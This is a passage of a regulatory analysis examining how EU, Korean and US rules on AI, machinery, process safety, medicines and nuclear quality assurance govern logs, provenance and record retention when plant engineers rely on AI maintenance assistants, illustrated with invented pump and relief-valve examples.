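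The duty to log relevant events is better interpreted as covering the equipment readings a plant assistant retrieves, as well as the question, the answer and any error messages. Without the readings, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from the data or the model. A provider could still leave them out and argue that the other records cover the relevant events. No court has had to decide this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

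Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Because equipment bearings last for years, a plant could reasonably conclude that the "appropriate" period for logs is much longer than six months. If an outside vendor runs the language model, neither duty may cover the vendor's own logs, because the provider and deployer may not control them and the vendor may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant.

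### Information, oversight and evidence

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

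Being aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since many of the students in the study by Manzey and colleagues followed a wrong diagnosis despite being warned to check.

None of these articles requires evidence for each claim in an answer. Article 13 comes closest, but its requirement applies to the system as a whole. The provider of the P-204 assistant could probably comply with a manual that says answers draw on the historian and the work orders, states what share of diagnoses is wrong, and advises engineers to confirm important ones. The assistant's answers would not have to cite a tag or a time window.

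Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, including the main elements of the decision. It excludes critical infrastructure, the category most relevant to plants.

### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026, and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law covers.

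One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A logging standard will probably do more than Article 12 itself to settle what providers record.

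Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a vendor can keep selling copies of the same design. The P-204 assistant was in use in November 2026 and would qualify, but it depends on a language model that its vendor may retire within a year or two. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change. If it does, few assistants that rely on online models will stay exempt for long.

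Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk class. For P-204, this could mean teaching the shift what information the assistant can't access. The European Union softened this duty in 2026 and specified that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### What counts as a safety component

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. The Annex III entry relevant to plants is safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

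Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment narrowed the first test by specifying what a safety function is, and its preamble excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance. The amendment did not change the second test. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) states that AI functions that only assist users are not automatically subject to high-risk duties if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.

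The second alternative matters for an assistant that advises on equipment. A vendor may intend the P-204 assistant only to reduce downtime, but a wrong answer such as "it can run until Friday" could leave a reactor without cooling. *The Commission's new Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, interprets the draft guidelines as counting incorrect outputs and missed detections as failures, whatever the provider intended. It adds that a general disclaimer against high-risk uses doesn't help a provider whose marketing promotes them.

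For infrastructure, the draft takes a narrower approach. Another law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system is intended as a safety component, which here means that it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity.
- Its use concerns the running of one of the listed services.
- The deployer is a "critical entity", an operator that a national government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

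The third condition is the Commission's interpretation and doesn't appear in Annex III. Under it, the same assistant could be high-risk at one power station but not at another.

### Where the draft guidelines draw the line

The best-known example for maintenance is a tool that analyses operating data from a gas pipeline to predict when the pipeline needs maintenance. The European Commission reasons that the tool doesn't directly control safety functions and that the existing safety systems keep working independently. McCann FitzGerald therefore list it as not high-risk. But they also list six safety functions that would make a system high-risk. One is detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if nobody acted on them, which a pipeline tool that finds corrosion seems to do.

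Other examples make the test less clear. The Commission says predictive maintenance is not a safety component, partly because the infrastructure can function without it. But it counts AI that detects overweight loads on weak bridges as a safety component. It compares that AI to an emergency button and notes that the bridge can be managed without it. Since this is true of both systems, it can't be what separates them. A more convincing distinction is whether another safeguard would prevent harm if the AI missed something. The pipeline has independent safety systems, while the AI on the bridge may be the only thing checking for heavy loads.

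The guidelines still appear to be a draft as of early December 2026. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, took comments until 23 July, and promised to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's article. The European Commission still refers readers of its examples to the draft, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published on 24 November, doesn't report adoption. The draft also predates the final wording of the July amendment, so some examples may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

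### Three assistants

Applied to three assistants, the draft gives these likely results:

| Assistant | Likely class | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises P-204's repair history | Not high-risk | It supplies information and protects nothing directly |
| Advises that P-204 can keep running | Usually not high-risk | Whether other safeguards would prevent harm if the advice were wrong |
| Monitors grid stability | High-risk at a designated critical entity | Whether it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown |

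**The history summary** is the easiest case because the draft excludes systems that merely inform, although a summary that left out a repair could still mislead someone. A provider who was unsure could use Article 6(3), which exempts Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but would have to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it in simplified form.

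Whether the advice to keep running makes the assistant high-risk depends on the equipment around the pump. Suppose P-204 cools a turbine at a power station that the government has designated as critical. If a separate protection system trips the turbine when it overheats, the assistant resembles the pipeline tool and is probably outside the high-risk class. Without such a system, the advice might be the last barrier before an accident, and the case for high-risk status is much stronger.

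This test works poorly because a provider classifies the assistant before selling it, while the condition of a plant's safeguards can change from week to week. At Texas City, an assistant would have been one precaution among several on paper, but all three of the tower's level instruments failed on the same day.

Whether the assistant's advice counts as high-risk may depend more on where the pump is than on how dangerous a failure would be. Refineries and chemical plants are not on the Annex III list, so if P-204 cooled a chemical reactor, the same advice could be high-risk only by the product route. A stand-alone assistant that reads a historian is usually not part of any product that needs outside assessment, so the high-risk duties would usually not apply to its most dangerous use.

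The grid monitor is the clearest candidate for high-risk status. In one European Commission example, AI detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, and McCann FitzGerald report that this is high-risk. In another, AI detects anomalies and warns the control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads. The Commission does not class this second system as high-risk, because the warning is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. Since both systems monitor the same kind of data and alert the same kind of person, a provider could probably influence the classification by how it describes the software.

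### Machinery has its own rules

Makers of AI-equipped machines faced overlapping duties under the AI Act and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The July amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

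The European Union requires these additions to reflect specified parts of the AI Act, including Article 12 on logging, Articles 13 and 14 on information and oversight, and Article 19 on the provider's retention of logs. Article 26, which includes the deployer's duty to keep logs, is not on the list. A manufacturer may therefore have to keep logs from an AI safety component while the plant that uses it has no matching duty.

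The AI Act still covers pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in industrial plants. The Commission can relax specific duties for them, including logging, where product law already protects people equally well.

The Machinery Regulation sets its own recording requirements for new machines. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or change to its configuration. Its control system must support a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. Control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also allow recording of data on how safety software reaches its decisions.

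The minimum retention periods differ widely. If all these rules had applied to records made on 9 November 2026, when the assistant answered the question about P-204, the periods would have ended as follows:

| Record | Minimum period | End |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | Six months | 9 May 2027 |
| Data on safety decisions by self-evolving machinery | One year | 9 November 2027 |
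| Log of a safety software upload to a machine | Five years | 9 November 2031 |

The investigator who arrives in late November 2028 could count on finding only the last of these. It might show which version of the safety software the pump's controller was running, but nothing about what the assistant told the shift.

The rule on safety decisions would rarely apply to a maintenance assistant, although it looks like the most useful one for auditors. It covers control systems and the software that performs safety functions, and an assistant that only answers questions is neither. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is also unclear whether the term covers a language model whose weights stay fixed after training. The retained data are kept only to show an authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies with the Regulation. The rule gives an engineer who wants to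 know why a machine stopped no right to see them.

The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component is also narrower, because it refers only to the safety of people, while the AI Act's includes property. A fault that could wreck an unattended pump but hurt nobody would count only under the AI Act's definition.

### A Korean law that reaches some plants

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has binding rules for AI in plants. It covers "high-impact" AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights, in fields that include energy supply, drinking-water production and the safe operation of nuclear facilities. Businesses that offer such AI must have a plan to explain its final results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically feasible. These criteria are closer to the evidence behind an answer than anything in Article 12, but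 for P-204 it might be enough to give "rising vibration and overdue greasing" as the criteria, without identifying the tag, time window or work order.

### Guidance for operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC published joint guidance with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025. It is not binding, but it is more specific about logs than any of these laws, and it is meant for critical infrastructure operators whether or not their AI is high-risk. Its example set-up is a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to plant data, much like the P-204 assistant. The agencies advise logging all of the system's operating data, including inputs, outputs and timestamps, under the AI's own identity.

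If "inputs" covers everything the language model receives, such a log would contain the vibration readings and work orders behind the P-204 answer. An investigator could then check each claim, but would have to work out which records support it, because the agencies don't ask for links between claims and records.

The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can make things up. The P-204 assistant complies on a literal reading, because the shift decides whether to keep the pump running. But if the shift accepts the answer without checking it, the model has in effect made the decision. For advisory systems, the agencies suggest feeding recommendations into the plant's existing change-management process, so that a person must approve each one. They also recommend training staff to check AI output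 by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

The guidance puts less emphasis on missed faults. Its fictional plan for an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead lists only the risk that the plant might replace equipment too early. Missing a failing generator would usually be worse, and a plant that copied the plan might test its assistant only for false alarms.

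CISA and ASD's ACSC also say that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be hard to produce, even where regulators require one, partly because a model's decisions are hard to trace or explain. They note that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT. Tracing a model's internal reasoning is indeed difficult, but recording the question, the retrieved records and the answer is much easier because ordinary software can save them.

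## What existing safety and quality rules require of plant records

Many plants have to justify decisions about equipment with records, whether the advice came from a person or an AI. The main rules for hazardous chemicals, medicines and nuclear power are decades old and in force, whereas the EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

As an invented example, suppose a relief valve, PSV-310, protects the reactor that pump P-204 cools. A relief valve opens automatically when the pressure exceeds a set limit. Technicians last tested this one in January 2022, so its five-year inspection is due in January 2027, but the inspection requires stopping the reactor. An engineer asks the assistant whether it can wait nine months, until the planned shutdown in October. The assistant says yes, because the valve passed its last two tests, the fluid is clean and the estimated risk stays within the plant's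 limit. The engineer postpones the inspection.

### Hazardous chemicals

The US workplace regulator, OSHA, has a rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, for processes that hold dangerous amounts of hazardous chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). The employer must document each inspection or test of relief devices, pumps, sensors and other process equipment. The record must include the date, the name (a signature isn't required) of the person who did the inspection or test, the equipment's serial number or other identifier, a description of the work, and the results.

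Inspections must be as frequent as manufacturers and good engineering practice recommend, and more frequent if operating experience shows a need. The rule has no matching provision for less frequent inspections after good results. Two passed tests therefore do not justify postponing the inspection of PSV-310 on their own, and the engineer also needs to show that good engineering practice supports the delay. API 510, an inspection code that many US plants follow, recommends testing relief devices at least every five years in typical service and every ten years in clean, non-corrosive service, unless documented experience or a risk assessment supports a longer interval. The case for postponement therefore depends on the claim that the fluid is clean, and the answer should cite evidence for it, such as the valve's condition when technicians last opened it.

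OSHA's rule sets no retention period for inspection records. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule with the same list of contents, which J. J. Keller's *Mechanical integrity* reproduces. The EPA rule's general retention period for such records is five years. A plant that kept records only that long could discard the January 2022 test report in January 2027, nine months before the postponed inspection. It could already have discarded the report of the previous test, so an auditor could not check that the valve passed both tests.

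The rule's section on management of change covers changes to equipment, technology and procedures, except for like-for-like replacements. Before making a change, the plant must address the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorize it. If the plant's written maintenance procedure sets a five-year inspection interval, postponing one inspection is a temporary exception to that procedure. It seems safer to treat the postponement as a change, although a plant could argue that it isn't one.

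If PSV-310 later failed to open and the reactor released its contents, the employer would have to start an investigation within 48 hours. The same applies to near misses that could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release. The report must list the contributing factors, and the employer must keep it for five years. The employer must keep hazard analyses, which identify what could go wrong, for the life of the process.

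An AI answer can't serve as an inspection record because nobody inspected anything. It could be part of the technical basis for the postponement if it identified the valve by serial number, cited the test reports and gave the source for the longer interval. OSHA's rule neither forbids this nor requires the plant to disclose that an AI system supplied the reasons.

### Medicines

eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) requires US drug plants to have a quality control unit with authority to approve or reject products and procedures. Plants must also check computer input and output for accuracy, and how often they do so depends on the system's complexity and reliability. The people who perform and double-check equipment maintenance must date and sign or initial a log, according to FindLaw's *Equipment cleaning and use log*. Records tied to a batch must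 generally be kept for at least a year after the batch expires.

Part 11 of the same title of US regulations governs electronic versions of such records. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) requires a system to log automatically when operators create, change or delete a record, without obscuring earlier entries. The plant must keep this audit trail for at least as long as the record. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. The signature must be linked to the record so that nobody can easily move it to another one.

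Part 11 applies to records that other rules of the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), already require. It doesn't decide which records a plant must create. If an engineer pasted an assistant's answer into a required investigation report, Part 11 would protect the pasted text but wouldn't make the plant keep the prompt or the retrieved readings unless another rule required them. The meaning of the signature matters here because an engineer who signs as the author of text that an assistant wrote conceals a fact that an auditor would want to know.

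Europe is revising its equivalent, Annex 11 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose current version dates from 2011. The proposed revision, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, comes jointly from the EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. Under the proposal, an audit trail should record who changed what, when and why. If someone alters a signed record, the system should either block the change or show the record as unsigned. The same safeguard would be valuable for an AI answer that someone edited after approval.

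The proposed audit trail covers "all manual user interactions", so it would record a question typed by an engineer but might not record queries that an assistant sent to the historian by itself. A plant could therefore have a compliant trail with no record of what the model retrieved.

### Generative models in medicines plants

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the first EU annex on AI in medicines manufacturing, is also still a draft. Its consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (4 November 2026). *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), from the EU's medicines agency, EMA, sets a target of sending the final texts of both annexes to the European Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication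 of Annex 22 in early 2027.

The draft says generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow them elsewhere, with qualified staff responsible for ensuring the output suits its purpose. An assistant's answer could therefore inform non-critical work but could not be the basis for a critical decision.

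By this test, a language model could probably advise on PSV-310 even at a medicines plant, because the valve protects workers and the draft's definition of a critical application doesn't include worker safety. Advice on whether a steriliser's temperature sensor can go another month without calibration would almost certainly be critical, because a wrong answer could leave medicines contaminated.

The draft excludes language models because it covers only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. This is a weak reason to exclude all language models, because some server software can now make their answers repeatable on a fixed set-up. Repeatability is also little evidence of accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. A better reason for caution is that the draft's other demands, such as proof that the test data played no part in training, are hard to meet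 for a model whose training data are unknown (PharmTech, 2026).

The exclusion may change. Many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026) also reports support in the consultation for potentially allowing generative AI. EMA gathered expert evidence on the annex in June and July.

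### Nuclear plants

The US rule on nuclear quality assurance, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, requires plants to keep enough records to provide evidence of activities affecting quality. Inspection and test records must identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable, and what the plant did about any deficiency. OSHA's list requires the results but not a statement of whether they were acceptable. Plants must be able to identify and retrieve all the records Appendix B requires.

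Appendix B leaves retention periods largely to the plant and other rules. NQA-1, an industry standard that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses, separates lifetime records from those a plant may eventually discard. Lifetime records include those of significant value in determining the cause of an accident. Under NQA-1, a document becomes a valid record only once an authorised person has signed, initialled, stamped or otherwise authenticated it.

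An AI answer could meet these conditions if the plant stored it with its evidence and an authorised person authenticated it, but it could still be wrong. For design work, Appendix B also requires a check by someone other than the original designer. An engineer who adopts an assistant's calculation is closer to being its author than its reviewer, so a second engineer should check it.

The engineer in the example would have less freedom at a US nuclear plant. If the mandatory testing code covered a relief valve, the plant would have to follow the code's intervals or get the NRC to authorise an alternative in advance. The assistant could help draft the request for an alternative, but the NRC would judge the evidence in it.

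Nuclear regulators have so far addressed AI mostly through general principles. In a joint paper in September 2024, the US, British and Canadian regulators considered a system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure, and advised documenting the system throughout its life. The paper creates no new requirements. The NRC's AI plan for 2023 to 2027 sorts systems by autonomy, and its lowest level of AI use is a machine that assists a human decision. The PSV-310 assistant would be at that level, but a wrong answer could have severe consequences, so a plant that considered only autonomy would underestimate the risk.

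### Functional safety

Functional safety concerns equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as a system that detects high pressure and shuts off the feed to a reactor. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for such electronic systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Regulators often treat compliance with these standards as good practice, though the standards aren't laws in themselves.

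The standards rate each safety function by how rarely it may fail when needed. For functions that act only occasionally, safety integrity level 2 means an average failure probability of at least 1 in 1,000 but less than 1 in 100. A plant has to support the rating with a specification of what the function must do, reliability calculations, validation results and records of periodic proof tests, which look for hidden faults. IEC 61511 also requires a functional safety assessment by a team that includes a senior, competent person from outside the design team. It sets no fixed number of years for keeping proof-test records.

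A spring-loaded valve like PSV-310 is mostly outside these standards because it has no electronics. But designers often count on such a valve when they decide how reliable the electronic shutdown has to be, so a longer gap between valve tests can undermine that calculation. The usual approximation for the average probability that a device has a hidden fault is

PFD = λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. Suppose λ is 0.01 a year for PSV-310 and the hazard analysis is based on the valve failing on no more than 3% of the occasions when it has to open. With five years between tests, the average probability of failure is 2.5%. Postponing the test by nine months raises it to 2.9%, still below the limit, so the assistant's claim about risk would be arithmetically correct.

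The 2.9% average understates the risk during the postponement because it includes five years that have already passed. During the nine extra months, the probability of a hidden fault is λ multiplied by the time since the last test, which averages 5.4 years, so the probability averages about 5.4%. If technicians tested the valve on time and repaired any fault, the average for the same nine months would be only about 0.4%. Postponing the test therefore makes the valve about 14 times as likely to be stuck during those months. An auditor could work this out from the formula and the dates, but not from the 2.9% figure alone.

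IEC 61511 comes close to requiring provenance for reliability calculations, because the data used in them must be credible, traceable, documented and justified. An AI answer could count as evidence if it identified the source of the failure rate, explained why that source applied to the valve in question and gave the full calculation, but not if it offered only the model's own estimate.

Learned models fit these standards badly when they are part of the safety function. Under IEC 61508, engineers specify the software's behaviour and then verify it, but they don't specify what each weight in a neural network should do. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in software at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

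ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, offers a more detailed approach. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** existing functional-safety standards are sufficient.
- **Class II:** existing standards aren't sufficient, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

The report also distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly. The PSV-310 assistant best fits the second description, although its influence passes through an engineer's decision. The report contains only guidance. A planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements.

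### The records behind the postponed inspection

The process-safety rule applies directly to PSV-310, and functional safety matters because the shutdown system's rating depends on the valve. The last two rows show the extra requirements that would apply if the reactor made a medicine or the valve were at a US nuclear plant.

| Regime | Record required | Does claim-level provenance supply it? |
|---|---|---|
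| Process safety | Date, tester, serial number, description and results of the last test | Yes, if the answer cites the test report |
| Process safety | Technical basis for the postponement | Mostly: it gives the sources and calculations, but an engineer must judge them |
| Process safety | Effect on safety and health | Partly: it covers the chance of failure but not necessarily the harm from a release |
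| Process safety | How long the change lasts | Yes, if the forecast covers all nine months |
| Process safety | Authorization | No |
| Functional safety | Traceable failure data and a revised calculation | Yes |
| Functional safety | Competent review of the effect on the shutdown system | No |
| Medicines | Signed maintenance log and any approval the quality unit must give | No |
| Nuclear | Authenticated record and the NRC's authorisation for a different test interval | No, although it supplies evidence for the request |

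Provenance supplies much of the factual basis that the rules require, but none of the approvals. None of the four regimes explicitly requires the plant to keep the engineer's question, the assistant's full answer or the model version. The engineer could write "clean service, two satisfactory tests, risk within limit" as the technical basis and never mention the assistant.

If the valve then failed partly because of the advice, the investigation report would have to list the advice as a contributing factor. But the investigators would first have to know that the engineer had asked, and OSHA's rule would not have required the plant to keep the answer.

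### Whether a signature is enough

Some regulators and lawyers consider the existing rules adequate because a qualified person remains responsible. A warning letter that the FDA sent to a Michigan drug manufacturer in April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), supports their view. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* that the company had relied too heavily on AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records, without adequate quality oversight. According to Hubmayr's *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, the company told investigators "The AI never told us it was required" when explaining why it had skipped process validation, a basic check that a process reliably makes what it should.

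The FDA did not need an AI-specific law to act. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, the law firm AGG interprets the FDA's letter as requiring authorised people to review and clear AI-generated documents before a plant uses them in regulated work. If the same principle applied to PSV-310, the engineer could not blame the assistant for a poor technical basis.

Defenders of the existing rules can also argue that it would be odd to require a full record of software's advice but none of a consultant's, so long as the engineer writes down sound reasons for the decision. US medicines plants must record their consultants' names, addresses, qualifications and type of service, but the provision that requires this doesn't cover the advice itself. An engineer who telephones a valve manufacturer may keep no record of the call.

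The comparison to a consultant is weaker than it seems, because an investigator can interview a consultant years later but can't recover a model's past answer by querying it again. An assistant may also give the same bad advice to hundreds of engineers. If a plant discovers that the assistant's advice on relief valves is wrong, it needs to find every other decision based on that advice, and signatures alone won't identify them.

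A signature shows that someone approved a decision, but not that they checked the evidence. This matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. Pharmaceutical Online describes an AI tool that proposed risk ratings for manufacturing problems at a European company. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. Reviewers noticed that one site never received a "high" only when they compared several months of ratings. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and some of its problems should have been rated high.

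The existing system arguably worked in this case, since a routine review found the error in records the company already kept. But those records included the tool's ratings. If the tool had only advised staff who then entered their own ratings, reviewers might have seen the pattern without being able to trace it to the model.

For the models it covers, the draft Annex 22 says that if a plant tests a model less because a person reviews its output, the plant should monitor that person's training and consistency and keep records of the review. In critical processes, the person may have to check every output. These provisions allow for mistakes by the reviewer, which requiring only a signature would not.

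The existing rules are good at establishing who is responsible, but they don't reliably preserve the information that person relied on. A plant can fix much of this without new legislation by attaching the assistant's answer and its evidence to the change record whenever an engineer relies on the answer. Software should do this automatically, because engineers may forget when they are in a hurry or prefer not to do it after making a mistake. For PSV-310, the plant should keep the attachment at least until technicians test the valve in October 2027, which will show whether it would have opened.
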